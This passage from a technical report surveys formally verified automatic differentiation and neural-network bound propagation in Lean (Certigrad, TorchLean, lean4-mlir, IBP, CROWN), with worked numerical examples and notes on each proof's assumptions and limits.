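Here $X$ stands for the values at the entries, some of which are random. The gradients that Certigrad samples are therefore right on average, though any one sample may be far off. The theorem requires that the graph is well-formed, that the derivatives and integrals exist, and that differentiation and integration can be swapped. Selsam and colleagues left some of these conditions out of their first specification and noticed only when they could not complete the proof. While working on the proof, they also found two mistakes in the code that reuses intermediate results.

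They used Certigrad to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and regenerate images, on the MNIST digits. Its loss fell as fast as the same model's did in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, but each pass through the data took 7% longer on two processor cores. They also wrote a tactic that proved the theorem's conditions for this model.

Certigrad rests on two large assumptions. One concerns the mathematics, because Selsam and colleagues took real numbers, integrals and the basic gradient rules as axioms instead of building them up. Their first set of axioms left out some conditions and was unsound, which is dangerous because a single false axiom can prove anything. They give the example of $x/x=1$ without the condition $x\neq0$:

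$$0=0\cdot1=0\cdot\frac00=\frac{0\cdot0}{0}=\frac00=1 .$$

Certigrad's developers later repaired the axioms without having to change the program. The other assumption concerns how the program runs. They replaced real numbers with floating-point numbers and used Eigen, a C++ library, for the tensor operations. They concede that this "technically invalidates the specification" and treat rounding as a separate, well-understood problem. Treating it separately seems reasonable for a small autoencoder, but less so for networks from an untrusted source.

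### The reverse sweep

Without random draws, backpropagation is easier to follow. Take the graph

$$v_1=wx+b,\qquad v_2=\operatorname{ReLU}(v_1),\qquad v_3=v_1v_2,$$

with $w=2$, $x=3$ and $b=-1$. The forward pass gives $v_1=5$, $v_2=5$ and $v_3=25$. For each value $v$, the reverse sweep computes $\bar v$, the rate at which the final output changes with $v$:

1. Set $\bar v_3=1$ and every other rate to 0.
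2. In $v_3=v_1v_2$, each factor's rate of change is the other factor. Add $v_2\bar v_3=5$ to $\bar v_1$ and $v_1\bar v_3=5$ to $\bar v_2$.
3. ReLU has slope 1 at positive inputs. Add $\bar v_2=5$ to $\bar v_1$, which is now 10.
4. In $v_1=wx+b$, the rates of change are $x$, $w$ and 1. So $\bar w=3\cdot10=30$, $\bar x=2\cdot10=20$ and $\bar b=10$.

The result is easy to check, because near these inputs the output is simply $(wx+b)^2$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $2\cdot5\cdot3=30$.

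The value $v_1$ affects the output both directly and through the ReLU, so the output's derivative with respect to $v_1$, written $\bar v_1$, is the sum of two contributions. A program that overwrites the first contribution with the second gets $\bar v_1=5$ and gradients of 15, 10 and 5. Training would still work here, as if the learning rate had been halved, and the loss curve would look normal. In larger graphs, the missing contribution can also change the gradient's direction.

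A forward sweep can also compute derivatives, by following a small change through the graph. If $w$ changes at rate 1 while $x$ and $b$ stay fixed, $v_1$ and $v_2$ both change at rate 3, and $v_3$ changes at rate $5\cdot3+5\cdot3=30$. But this gives only the derivative with respect to $w$. The digits classifier has 650 weights and offsets, so it would need 650 forward sweeps to compute all the derivatives that a single reverse sweep gives.

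### TorchLean's two-stage proof

In the May 2026 paper, George and colleagues first prove that the two sweeps agree, and then that the forward sweep computes the derivative. Write $J_G(x;\delta)$ for the forward sweep's result when the inputs change by $\delta$, and $B_G(x;s)$ for the reverse sweep's result when it starts from the rates $s$ at the output. The first stage is the identity

$$\langle J_G(x;\delta),\,s\rangle=\langle\delta,\,B_G(x;s)\rangle ,$$

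where the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add up the products. Mathematicians call two maps related in this way adjoint. In the example with $s=1$, the left side is $30\,\delta_w+20\,\delta_x+10\,\delta_b$, and so is the right. With the overwriting bug, the right side would be only half as large.

The identity can't detect a mistake that affects both sweeps equally. If a programmer mistakenly used $x$ as the slope of $x^2$ in both sweeps, the two sides would still match. The second stage is there to rule out such mistakes.

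George and colleagues state the first stage for any type of number that supplies the required operations, naming floats and intervals as examples. The identity is false in general for floats. The function $a+(b+c)$, with changes of $2^{24}$, 1 and 1 in its inputs, is a counterexample. In binary32 the forward sweep gives $2^{24}+(1+1)=2^{24}+2$. The reverse sweep gives a rate of 1 for each input, and adding the products from left to right gives $(2^{24}+1)+1=2^{24}$. The proof needs laws such as associativity and distributivity, but the number interface printed in the paper lists only operations, so the laws have to come from elsewhere. TorchLean's *Proof Systems Beyond Bounds* lists separate local results for the reals and for semirings, which are number systems in which addition and multiplication obey the usual laws. The overstatement doesn't affect the final theorem, which is about real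 numbers.

For the second stage, George and colleagues flatten all the tensors into ordinary vectors and use the definition of a derivative from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The Fréchet derivative of a function $f$ at $x$ is the linear map $Df(x)$ for which

$$f(x+h)=f(x)+Df(x)\,h+r(h),\qquad\frac{\|r(h)\|}{\|h\|}\to0\ \text{ as } h\to0 .$$

In coordinates it is the matrix of partial derivatives. If the forward sweep computes $Df(x)\,\delta$, the first stage gives

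$$\langle\delta,\,B_G(x;s)\rangle=\langle Df(x)\,\delta,\,s\rangle=\langle\delta,\,Df(x)^{\top}s\rangle$$

for every $\delta$. This is only possible if

$$B_G(x;s)=Df(x)^{\top}s ,$$

which is the theorem. For a loss, the output is a single number, and starting from $s=1$ gives the gradient.

### Local rules and induction

The theorem assumes that each operation's forward and backward rules match its derivative. For an affine layer, $f(x)=Wx+b$, this is almost immediate:

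$$Df(x)=W,\qquad \text{forward: } W\delta,\qquad \text{backward: } W^{\top}s .$$

The weights are inputs to the graph as well, and the rate for $W_{ij}$ is $s_ix_j$.

Softmax takes more work because every output depends on every input. Writing $p=\operatorname{softmax}(x)$, the change in output $i$ is

$$p_i\Big(\delta_i-\sum_jp_j\delta_j\Big).$$

If softmax is given two equal scores, for instance, both outputs are $1/2$. Raising the first score at rate 1 then changes the outputs at rates $1/4$ and $-1/4$, so they still sum to 1. Softmax's derivative matrix is symmetric, so the formula for the forward derivative also computes the backward pass.

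This shortcut fails for the logarithm of the softmax. TorchLean's *Autograd Proofs*, a guide chapter on the May code, gives the forward rule as $\delta_i-\sum_jp_j\delta_j$. The transposed rule is

$$s_i-p_i\sum_js_j ,$$

and a programmer who reused the forward formula would get wrong gradients from a program that ran without complaint. For the usual classification loss, the sweep starts with $-1$ at the correct label $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The rule then gives $p_i$ for each wrong label and $p_y-1$ for the right one. In the digits classifier, multiplying these by pixel $x_j$ gives the gradients for all 640 weights.

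Local rules are enough because a graph grows one entry at a time. Let $F(x)$ be the list of all values computed so far, and let the next operation be $h$. The longer graph computes the list $F(x)$ followed by $h(F(x))$. If $a$ holds the rates for the earlier entries and $q$ the rate for the new one, the chain rule gives

$$D\big(F,\,h\circ F\big)(x)^{\top}(a,q)=DF(x)^{\top}\Big(a+Dh(F(x))^{\top}q\Big).$$

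The right-hand side is one step of the reverse sweep. It passes $q$ back through the operation's rule, adds the result to the rates of the earlier entries, and continues on the shorter graph. If the sweep is correct for the shorter graph, it is correct for the longer one. The addition, which the buggy program omitted, follows directly from the transpose. So George and colleagues need a proof for each operation but not for each model.

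TorchLean can also run a program immediately, as PyTorch does, and record the operations on a "tape". The paper includes a proof that each such run has a matching graph with the same values and gradients.

### Which operations have proofs

The paper's list of operations in May 2026 comes to roughly this:

| Derivative theorem | Operations |
|---|---|
| At every input | Addition, multiplication, matrix products, convolution, tanh, sigmoid, softmax, layer normalization, most standard losses |
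| Under a condition | ReLU and absolute value (input not 0), logarithm and square root (input positive), reciprocal (input not 0), maximum and minimum (no ties) |
| None | Max and average pooling, dropout with freshly drawn masks |

George and colleagues also have theorems for some larger blocks, including attention and parts of a transformer, and for one step of a simple recurrent network. In May they had none for a complete GPT-style model or for a decoder block with a causal mask. Some of the missing proofs are probably not difficult and just haven't been done. Average pooling, for example, is linear, so its derivative should be among the easiest to prove.

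The theorem covers first derivatives only. Applying it to the reverse sweep doesn't give second derivatives, because the sweep contains non-smooth operations, such as the on-off switch in ReLU's backward rule.

By November 2026, TorchLean's code had a single table of operators, each with a stored backward rule. According to its README, the operators with a fixed number of inputs have 166 numerical inputs in total, and each input is covered by a "derivative certificate". A certificate here is a Lean theorem, not the solver output that verifiers call a certificate. The theorem treats all of an operator's numerical inputs together and holds when its conditions are met, such as a nonzero divisor for division. Concatenation, which takes any number of inputs, has its own theorem.

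The `op_cert` command registers a theorem as a certificate only if its statement relates the operator's forward function to its stored backward rule in the prescribed form. This prevents someone filling in such a table from using a statement that is true but empty, such as "the backward rule equals the backward rule". A separate script fails if any of the 166 inputs lacks a certificate.

The `op_deriv` tactic is for backward rules written by hand. In the README's example, which is softplus again, it proves in one line that the function is differentiable and that $e^x/(1+e^x)$ gives its backward rule. Given the wrong formula from the Certigrad example, it should stop and show the equation it can't prove. Unlike Selsam and colleagues, the TorchLean developers don't have to assume the differentiation rules, because Mathlib has proofs of them.

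### Kinks

At zero, ReLU has a corner. Its slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so it has no derivative there, but software has to return something. PyTorch and TensorFlow return 0. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, discuss a known example of how this goes wrong:

$$f(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}(x)-\operatorname{ReLU}(-x).$$

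The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. If the software uses $c$ as ReLU's slope at zero, the reverse sweep at $x=0$ gives $c-c\cdot(-1)=2c$, which is 0 under the usual convention $c=0$.

Setting $c=\tfrac12$ would fix this program. But $\operatorname{ReLU}(\operatorname{ReLU}(x))-\operatorname{ReLU}(-x)$ also equals $x$, and there the sweep gives $c^2+c=\tfrac34$ instead of the correct derivative, 1. No single value of $c$ works for both programs.

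Earlier work had shown that, for a large class of programs, the inputs with wrong derivatives form a set of measure zero, so a random real number would almost never land on one. As Lee and colleagues point out, this offers no comfort for real software, because the numbers a computer can store also form a set of measure zero. They construct a program whose computed derivative is wrong at every machine number. A simplified version, for a set $M$ of machine numbers and any nonzero constant $\mu$, is

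$$x+\mu\sum_{c\in M}\Big[(x-c)-\operatorname{ReLU}(x-c)+\operatorname{ReLU}(c-x)\Big].$$

Each bracket is always zero, so the program computes $x$, whose derivative is 1. At any machine number, however, backpropagation evaluates one of the brackets at its kink, assigns it a slope of 1, and returns $1+\mu$.

Lee and colleagues prove that if every neuron has its own trainable offset, or bias, as in ordinary networks, the sweep returns the true derivative with respect to the parameters wherever that derivative exists. Suppose a neuron's input is exactly at the kink. Raising or lowering the neuron's bias moves the input to one side or the other. If the network's output depended on this neuron to first order, the two directions would give different slopes, and the output would have no derivative there. So where the derivative exists, the sweep multiplies its arbitrary value $c$ by zero. The argument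 doesn't apply to the program for $x$, because its two ReLUs have no biases of their own.

A network with biases can still have parameter settings at which it has no derivative. Lee and colleagues bound the share of such settings by $n/|M|$, where $n$ is the number of kinks in the activation functions and $|M|$ is the number of machine numbers. For a million ReLUs, about $2^{32}$ machine numbers and one input image, the bound is roughly 1 in 4,300. It rises to about 0.7% for a batch of 32 images. For all 60,000 MNIST training images, or for 16-bit parameters, it exceeds 100% and therefore rules nothing out. The bound also treats every setting as equally likely, but training makes some settings more likely than others. For example, if biases start at zero, a blank patch of an image puts a convolutional neuron exactly on its kink.

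Even at a kink, backpropagation returns a limit of true derivatives at nearby parameter settings, provided that every neuron has a bias and the software uses 0 or 1 as ReLU's slope at zero. This limit is a Clarke subderivative, a standard substitute for the derivative at corners. The result doesn't cover max-pooling or shortcuts around a ReLU, and convolution layers usually fail the bias condition because many outputs share one bias. Many image classifiers have at least one of these features.

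Lee and colleagues report that Bertoin and colleagues (2021) tested how often the convention matters in practice by sampling 32-bit parameter settings for several image classifiers and comparing the gradients for $c=0$ and $c=1$. The gradients were the same at every sampled setting when backpropagation ran in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, the share of settings where they differed was often large and sometimes reached 100%, presumably because rounding pushes many small values to exactly zero. These results don't contradict the theorems of Lee and colleagues, which assume that backpropagation makes no rounding errors, but they suggest that kinks matter more in practice than real-number theory would imply.

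TorchLean's theorem that backpropagation computes the derivative requires every ReLU input to be nonzero, which is stricter than necessary for networks with biases. In the November code, "convention certificates" record what the backward rule returns at a kink without labelling it a derivative. George and colleagues leave any proof about Clarke subderivatives to future work.

### The lean4-mlir project

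*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* (Koonce, 2026) describes another Lean project, lean4-mlir, which generates code for training networks. Like TorchLean, it has a theorem for each layer's backward rule and combines these theorems using the chain rule. According to the project's README, *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* (Koonce, 2026), the November 2026 version has proofs for five complete image classifiers: ResNet-34, MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-Tiny. ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer, and TorchLean's May paper had no complete proof for this kind of model.

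Koonce also connects the proofs to the generated code. The generator builds the backward pass as a Lean data structure, and a "bridge theorem" proves that this structure computes the derivative. For a ReLU layer, the generated code passes the gradient back where the input is positive and passes back zero elsewhere. The theorem assumes that no input is exactly zero. A small printer then turns the structure into text for a compiler, and from that point on the project relies on testing.

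The April 2026 version of Koonce's book listed 30 axioms, including the derivatives of ReLU and softmax and the backward rules of whole layers. By June, only Lean's three standard axioms remained, and a separate program had rechecked 49 of the main theorems. Selsam and colleagues had also started with convenient assumptions and tightened them later, but they kept their mathematical axioms.

Some of the June theorems are weaker than their names suggest, so the number of theorems is a poor guide to how much a project has proved. Mathlib's derivative function returns zero wherever a function has no derivative. For a ReLU layer with inputs $(0,1)$, it returns zero for both coordinates, even though the second input is away from the kink. Koonce defined the backward functions for ReLU, max-pooling and a small multilayer network directly as Mathlib's derivative. The theorem that these functions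 are correct is then true by definition, much like the tautologies that `op_cert` rejects. Koonce acknowledges this and proves separate, non-trivial theorems for points away from kinks.

The generated code can train full-sized models. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ResNet-34 reached 74.14% accuracy and ViT-Tiny 71.61%. Every network in the book's chapters finished within 0.2 percentage points of a reference version in JAX.

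Automatic differentiation also has a large theoretical literature. Lee and colleagues cite nine papers proving that it is correct everywhere for programs built only from differentiable functions. Some of this work covers languages in which functions can take other functions as inputs, which a fixed computation graph can't express. These proofs are about idealised languages over real numbers, whereas the proofs in Certigrad, TorchLean and lean4-mlir are about particular pieces of software.

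### Gradients with rounding

All these gradient theorems are about real numbers. TorchLean has separate bounds for rounding in the reverse sweep, and lean4-mlir has its own for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. Koonce compared those bounds with the rounding errors in an actual training run that reached 97.8% accuracy:

| Quantity | Proved limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Error in a score | 5,100 | $1.6\times10^{-5}$ |
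| Error in an updated output-layer weight | 1.25 | $7.5\times10^{-9}$ |

The proved limits are correct but too loose to be useful here. An error of 1.25 would be more than twice the largest weight in the trained network, which was about 0.52. As with the forward bounds, the limits exceed the actual errors mainly because those errors tend to cancel.

ReLU's backward rule depends on the sign of a rounded number, so a tiny error near zero can add or remove a whole contribution to the gradient. Koonce's theorem therefore requires each ReLU input to be further from zero than its rounding error. In the training run, rounding changed none of 29.5 million signs, which is reassuring for this network, but it is one small model on an easy task.

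With unusual weights, rounded gradients can be wrong by any amount. Suppose a reverse sweep multiplies twice by $2^{-100}$ and then twice by $2^{75}$. In exact arithmetic, a starting rate of 1 becomes $2^{-50}$. In binary32, the intermediate product $2^{-200}$ is too small to represent, so the sweep returns 0. Starting from $2^{60}$ avoids the underflow and gives the exact answer, $2^{10}$. The computed gradient is therefore not proportional to the starting rate, although a true gradient must be.

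*Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that for almost any function on floating-point inputs and almost any choice of gradients, some network computes that function exactly while backpropagation returns those gradients. This holds for common activation functions, including ReLU and tanh, and for formats from 8 to 64 bits. For instance, a network could classify digits correctly while backpropagation returns a gradient of zero for every image.

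Park and colleagues suggest that this could protect a network against attacks that follow its gradient. It could also mislead a tester who searches for adversarial images by following the gradient, since the tester would find none and might conclude that the network is robust. Robustness bounds computed from the forward graph don't have this weakness. Like the result of Hwang and colleagues on exact intervals, the theorem shows only that such networks exist.

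### Convergence and the quality of the model

An exact gradient doesn't guarantee that training converges. Take the loss $\theta^2$, whose gradient is $2\theta$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta-2\eta\,\theta=(1-2\eta)\,\theta .$$

With $\eta=1.1$, the factor is $-1.2$, so the distance from $\theta$ to the minimum grows by 20% at every step. TorchLean includes a proof that its basic update subtracts the learning rate times the gradient. The theorem also applies to this diverging run. In the May code, it did not cover momentum or Adam, a widely used optimiser.

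Koonce also proves that if the error in the gradient is small enough, a suitable step still lowers the loss. For a linear classifier, the theorem gives an explicit constant for how small the step must be. The condition on the error gets harder to meet as training proceeds, because the true gradient shrinks near a minimum while the rounding error may not. For deep networks, the smoothness that such a theorem requires is still an assumption. Real training also estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so a step that lowers the loss on that batch may raise it on the other examples.

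A correct gradient is useful only if the loss is also right. In the broadcasting accident with 1,024 differences, or with an attention mask that leaks the next token, backpropagation would compute the exact gradient of the wrong objective. Even with the right objective, unrepresentative data can produce a poor model. One demonstration in Koonce's project uses the book's networks to recognise plant diseases from photographs of leaves. The classifier is 99.57% accurate on photographs taken in a laboratory and 17.80% accurate on those taken in the field.

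## Proofs that interval and CROWN bounds are sound

A gradient describes how a network responds to tiny changes around a single input, but a robustness guarantee has to cover every input in a region, and over the real numbers there are infinitely many. Bound propagation handles them all in one calculation by passing bounds through the computation graph instead of single values. A proof can use loose bounds as long as they never exclude a value the network can produce.

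A network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons is enough to compare the main methods. Its output is

$$y=\operatorname{ReLU}(a)+\operatorname{ReLU}(b),\qquad a=x_1+x_2,\quad b=x_1-x_2 .$$

The largest possible output $y$ is 2, which the network reaches whenever $x_1=1$. Both $y<3.5$ and $y<2.5$ are therefore true, but the second is harder to prove.

### Interval bound propagation

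Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives every value in the graph a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$. A linear layer's output is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper bound and every input with a negative weight is at its lower bound. Let $W^+$ hold the positive weights and $W^-$ the sizes of the negative ones, so that $W=W^+-W^-$. With offsets $c$, the new bounds are

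$$l'=W^+l-W^-u+c,\qquad u'=W^+u-W^-l+c .$$

TorchLean's *Verification*, a guide chapter on the May code, applies this to $3x_1-2x_2+0.5$ with $x_1$ in $[0,1]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1,2]$. The smallest value is $0-4+0.5=-3.5$ and the largest is $3+2+0.5=5.5$. ReLU never decreases, so its rule applies ReLU to both ends of the interval.

In the two-neuron network, $a$ and $b$ can each be anything from −2 to 2. After the ReLUs, each value lies between 0 and 2, and adding them gives

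$$0\le y\le 4 .$$

This doesn't even prove that $y$ is below 3.5. $y$ could reach 4 only if $a$ and $b$ were both 2 at the same time, but $a$ is 2 only at $x_1=1,\,x_2=1$, and $b$ is 2 only at $x_1=1,\,x_2=-1$. IBP doesn't track that $a$ and $b$ depend on the same inputs.

The bounds after a single linear layer are exact, meaning that some input in the region reaches each of them. Later layers combine extremes that can't occur together, so the bounds usually get looser with depth, but IBP takes only roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

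### Linear bounds and substitution

TorchLean co-author Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN in 2018. CROWN bounds each value above and below by linear functions of the input, which allows terms to cancel. Linear layers need no approximation, and neither does a ReLU whose input $z$ has a known sign. Given bounds $l\le z\le u$, the ReLU outputs $z$ if $l\ge0$ and 0 if $u\le0$.

When $l<0<u$, the neuron is "unstable", and CROWN encloses the bent graph of ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line goes through $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$:

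$$\operatorname{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

This is easy to verify. For negative $z$ the right-hand side is at least 0, because $z\ge l$. For positive $z$ it exceeds $z$ by

$$\frac{-l\,(u-z)}{u-l},$$

which can't be negative, because $l<0$ and $z\le u$.

The lower line can be $\alpha z$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When $z$ is positive, $\alpha z$ is at most $z$, and when $z$ is negative, $\alpha z$ is at most 0. A slope outside this range is unsound. With $\alpha=1.2$, for example, the line is at 2.4 when $z=2$, above the true output of 2.

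To find an upper bound on an output, CROWN works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace each ReLU by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute the linear layer below and collect terms. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Set each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression largest.

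In the example, both neurons have the interval $[-2,2]$, so the upper line is $z/2+1$ and

$$y\;\le\;\Big(\frac a2+1\Big)+\Big(\frac b2+1\Big)=\frac{a+b}{2}+2=x_1+2\;\le\;3 .$$

So $y$ is below 3.5. The bound improves on IBP because $x_2$ cancels when the two lines are added as formulas. Taking the maximum of each line first would give $2+2=4$ again. The bound is still 1 too high. At $x_1=x_2=1$, for instance, $b$ is 0 and its ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line gives 1.

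The lines depend on the intervals $[l,u]$ for the neurons, so a solver must compute those intervals first, either with IBP or by running the backward calculation once for each hidden neuron. The second option gives tighter intervals but takes much longer in a large network. auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for these methods, supports both. It is named after "linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis" (LiRPA), the family of methods that includes CROWN. CROWN also extends to smooth activations such as $\tanh$, using tangents and chords in place of the ReLU lines.

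### Optimised slopes

α-CROWN searches for the lower slopes that give the best final bound. To see why the choice matters, take the output $\tfrac12z-\operatorname{ReLU}(z)$ with $z$ in $[-2,2]$. It equals $-|z|/2$, so it is never positive. Replacing the ReLU by its lower line gives

$$\tfrac12z-\operatorname{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\big(\tfrac12-\alpha\big)z .$$

With $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$, the right-hand side can be as large as 1. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ it is always 0, which is the exact maximum. In a real network the best slope for one neuron depends on all the layers after it, so α-CROWN adjusts the slopes together by following the gradient of the final bound. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a true bound, so the search can stop at any time, and a bad search only makes the bound looser.

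α-CROWN can't improve the bound of 3 in the two-neuron network. Both output weights are positive, so the upper bound uses no lower lines. The slopes do affect the lower bound. With both slopes at 0, it is the exact minimum, 0. With both at 1, it is

$$y\ge a+b=2x_1\ge-2,$$

which is worse than the 0 from IBP. CROWN is therefore not always tighter than IBP, and a verifier can compute both and keep the better bound.

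### Splitting neurons

To prove that $y$ is below 2.5, one has to remove the approximation itself. Each neuron is either on or off, so the square of inputs divides into four parts, and $y$ is linear in each:

| $a$ | $b$ | $y$ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| on | off | $x_1+x_2$ | 2 |
| off | on | $x_1-x_2$ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

Together these cases give the true maximum, 2. Splitting only one neuron is not enough. If $a$ is on and $b$ keeps its upper line, the bound is

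$$y\le a+\frac b2+1=\tfrac32x_1+\tfrac12x_2+1\le3 ,$$

which is no improvement.

A network with $n$ unstable neurons can have up to $2^n$ cases. Verifiers limit this growth with branch and bound, which splits one neuron at a time and stops wherever the bound already proves the claim. When $a$ is off, the claim that $y$ is below 2.5 needs no second split, because $y\le b/2+1\le2$.

β-CROWN computes bounds within each case and makes use of the conditions that define it. When both neurons are on, $y$ is $2x_1$, and the smallest value of $2x_1$ over the whole square is −2. But this case only covers the part of the square where $a\ge0$ and $b\ge0$. There, for any non-negative $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$,

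$$y\;\ge\;2x_1-\beta_1(x_1+x_2)-\beta_2(x_1-x_2),$$

because the subtracted terms can't be negative. With $\beta_1=\beta_2=1$ the right-hand side is 0, so $y$ is at least 0 in this case. As with α, every allowed choice of β gives a true bound, and the solver searches for a good one.

### One operation at a time

Proofs of soundness for these methods start with a condition on individual operations. Let $\tau$ be an operation, $\hat\tau$ the rule that computes bounds for it, and $\gamma(A)$ the set of values that the bounds $A$ allow. In the notation of George and colleagues, the rule is sound when

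$$x_i\in\gamma(A_i)\ \text{for every } i\;\Longrightarrow\;\tau(x_1,\dots,x_k)\in\gamma\big(\hat\tau(A_1,\dots,A_k)\big).$$

In words, if every input is within its bounds, the output is within the bounds that the rule computes.

A rule that fails this condition is easy to write. Applying the operation to both ends of the interval is correct for ReLU, but for $x^2$ on $[-1,1]$ it gives $[1,1]$, which excludes every true output except 1. TorchLean's rule for squares uses 0 as the lower bound whenever the interval contains 0.

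Sine and cosine rise and fall repeatedly, so their values at an interval's endpoints may not bound them either. TorchLean evaluates the function at the interval's midpoint and adds and subtracts half the interval's width, which is sound because neither function has a slope steeper than 1. It then clips the result to $[-1,1]$. For $\sin x$ on $[0,\pi]$, this gives about $[-0.57,\,1]$, while the true range is $[0,1]$. The bound is loose, but it avoids a separate proof for each rising or falling stretch of the curve.

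For $\tanh$ and the sigmoid function, applying the rule to both ends works because neither function ever decreases. Mathlib already had a theorem proving this for the sigmoid but none under the expected name for $\tanh$, so the TorchLean developers proved the $\tanh$ case from its derivative.

### The IBP theorem for whole graphs

A theorem in the May code, `cert_encloses_semantics`, extends these local facts to whole graphs. TorchLean's *Proof-level IBP certificate soundness for the graph dialect* gives its hypotheses:

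1. Every entry in the graph uses only earlier entries.
2. Every operation is on a supported list.
3. Every stored interval is the one that the IBP rule computes from the earlier intervals.
4. Every value is the one that the operation computes from the earlier values.
5. Every network input lies in its interval.

Another induction along the graph proves that every value lies in its interval. In the two-neuron network, the inputs are in $[-1,1]$ by hypothesis, so the linear rule places $a$ and $b$ in $[-2,2]$, the ReLU rule places their outputs in $[0,2]$, and the last linear rule places $y$ in $[0,4]$.

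A second theorem removes hypotheses 3 and 4. It covers two specific Lean functions, one that evaluates a graph and one that computes its intervals, and TorchLean's *End-to-end IBP soundness* proves that both follow the rules. A user then only has to show that the graph is in order, its operations are supported, and the inputs lie in their intervals.

The two theorems apply only to entries that have both a value and an interval. The functions return nothing when a weight is missing or two sizes don't match, and the theorems hold vacuously for an entry with no interval. A robustness proof therefore also has to establish that the output's value and interval exist.

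The guide lists the supported operations as addition, subtraction, elementwise multiplication, linear layers, products with fixed weight matrices, ReLU, $\tanh$, sigmoid, sine and cosine, along with inputs and constants. These are enough for fully connected networks of any size. The list leaves out convolution, softmax and layer normalization, so the theorem doesn't apply to most image classifiers or to transformers.

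The theorems are about real numbers, while the checkers that people run use floating-point numbers. The second theorem is also about a version of the function that returns nothing when an earlier interval is missing, whereas the fast version that people run assumes the interval is there. This difference should be harmless for a well-ordered graph with all its data, but rounding can still make a computed interval slightly too narrow. TorchLean's separate theorem about outward rounding addresses the rounding problem for small ReLU networks.

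The verifier stores the weights of a matrix product outside the graph, so the IBP proofs use their own definition of what a graph computes. Applying their result to the definition used elsewhere in TorchLean requires a proof that the two definitions agree for the network in question.

### From score bounds to robustness

The margin lemma turns bounds on a classifier's scores into a robustness guarantee. Suppose that for every input $x$ in a region $R$ and every class $k$, the score $f_k(x)$ lies between $\underline z_k$ and $\overline z_k$. If the correct class $y$ satisfies

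$$\underline z_y>\max_{k\ne y}\overline z_k ,$$

then the classifier chooses $y$ throughout $R$. The proof takes one line, since for every rival $k$

$$f_y(x)\ge\underline z_y>\overline z_k\ge f_k(x).$$

The inequality has to be strict. If two scores can be equal, the answer may depend on how the program breaks ties.

The lemma reduces a claim about infinitely many images to a few comparisons between numbers, but it can fail to prove robustness for classifiers that are clearly robust. TorchLean's guide has an example with one input $x$ in $[0,1]$ and the scores $x$ and $x-0.1$. The first score is always higher by 0.1, but IBP gives the intervals $[0,1]$ and $[-0.1,0.9]$, which overlap, so the lemma can't prove that the classifier is robust.

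The remedy is to bound the difference between the scores instead of each score separately. CROWN's backward calculation can start from any weighted sum of outputs, including $f_y-f_k$. In the example, $x$ cancels and leaves 0.1. A classifier with ten classes needs nine such calculations, one for each rival class.

The digits classifier shows how much this can matter. With separate intervals, the right digit's lead over a rival $k$ has to exceed

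$$0.02\sum_{j=1}^{64}\big(\lvert W_{yj}\rvert+\lvert W_{kj}\rvert\big).$$

Bounding the difference reduces this to the formula for linear classifiers from the start of the report, which has $\lvert W_{yj}-W_{kj}\rvert$ in place of the two separate terms. If a pixel has weight 3 for both digits, it adds 0.12 to the required lead with separate intervals and nothing when the difference is bounded directly. Subtracting the rows of the last weight matrix before computing the intervals gives IBP the same benefit.

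### TorchLean's proofs for CROWN

TorchLean's CROWN theorems depend on more assumptions than its IBP theorems. The most self-contained one covers networks with two linear layers of any width, including the two-neuron network. It states that the computed output bounds contain a network's true output for every input in the region. TorchLean's *Soundness of affine relaxations (CROWN / LiRPA)* lists this theorem together with a proof that the upper ReLU line is sound in all three cases (on, off and unstable).

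For general graphs, one theorem covers any rule for computing linear bounds, but it assumes that the rule is sound. TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)* explains that plain CROWN, α-CROWN and β-CROWN can therefore share one proof, as long as each method's local rules are proved sound. According to TorchLean's *CROWN/LiRPA soundness proofs (overview)*, a separate large module contains these local proofs for α-CROWN and β-CROWN. The general theorem has no binary32 version yet. That version would need a further proof about rounding, plus assumptions about functions such as $\exp$ and $\tanh$.

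The rules in these proofs work forwards from the inputs, attaching two linear functions of the input to each entry. In the two-neuron network this gives a bound of 3, the same as working backwards. In deeper networks the forward bound is often looser, because the lines have to be chosen before it is clear whether later layers will need an upper or a lower bound. The May code also has a backward pass for score differences, described in TorchLean's *NN.MLTheory.CROWN.Graph.Engine*, but none of the main theorems that the guide recommends citing covers it.

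Operations without a linear rule fall back to their IBP interval, which becomes a pair of constant bounds. TorchLean's *α-CROWN transfer step (graph dialect)* lists the operations that have a linear rule. Comparing that list with the one for IBP gives:

| Operation | IBP rule in the theorem | α-CROWN rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, product with fixed weights | Yes | Linear |
| ReLU | Yes | Linear |
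| Addition, subtraction, elementwise product | Yes | Constant, from IBP |
| Tanh, sigmoid, sine, cosine | Yes | Constant, from IBP |
| Sum over a vector, reshape, flatten | No | Linear |
| Softmax, layer normalization, convolution | No | Constant, from IBP |

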